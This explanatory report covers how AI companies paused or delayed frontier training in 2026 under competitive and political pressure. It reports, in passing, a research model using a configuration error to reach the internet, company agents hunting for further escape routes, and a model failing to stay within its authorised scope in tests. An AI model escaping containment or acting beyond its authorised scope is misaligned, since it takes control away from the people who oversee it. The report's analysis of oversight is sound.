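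President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Companies in a race would need a government to enforce a slowdown, and neither government was willing to do so. Competitors who agree to slow down could also be forming an illegal cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

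Later that month, OpenAI again stopped on its own, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It had teams of AI agents look for other ways a model could get out. They found several, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after making repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed them. OpenAI kept to its pause until it was satisfied, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree before resuming.

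During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. This restraint cost more, since the company had a finished product to sell. But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and the decision did not commit it to holding back later models.

Anthropic then delayed a model although no accident had prompted it. On 30 November, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, while smaller research projects continued.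 Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help develop better ones. Amodei suggested that the law should make every company wait longer, about 60 to 90 days. This is what one would expect of a company that fears being overtaken, because its rivals would have to obey the stricter limit too.

Anthropic's share price rose by 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public, raising $81.3 billion. Other news helped, since a broker recommended the shares that day and they joined a major stock index. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that markets force every AI company to go as fast as it can.

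These decisions show some control over how companies build AI. They changed which experiments ran, how closely people monitored the models and what many engineers worked on. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has changed the direction of the technology. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted less than four weeks in total, and Anthropic's planned delay is about six weeks, compared with the one or two years that Amodei hoped to gain. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would affect the direction of development as well as its pace. But they did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

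Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December 2026. Amodei has said he will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January. Starting on schedule would prove little, because the safeguards might be ready by then. An extension while OpenAI and Google continued to train larger models would be better evidence that a company can hold back under competition, particularly if it lasted long enough for Anthropic to lose customers.
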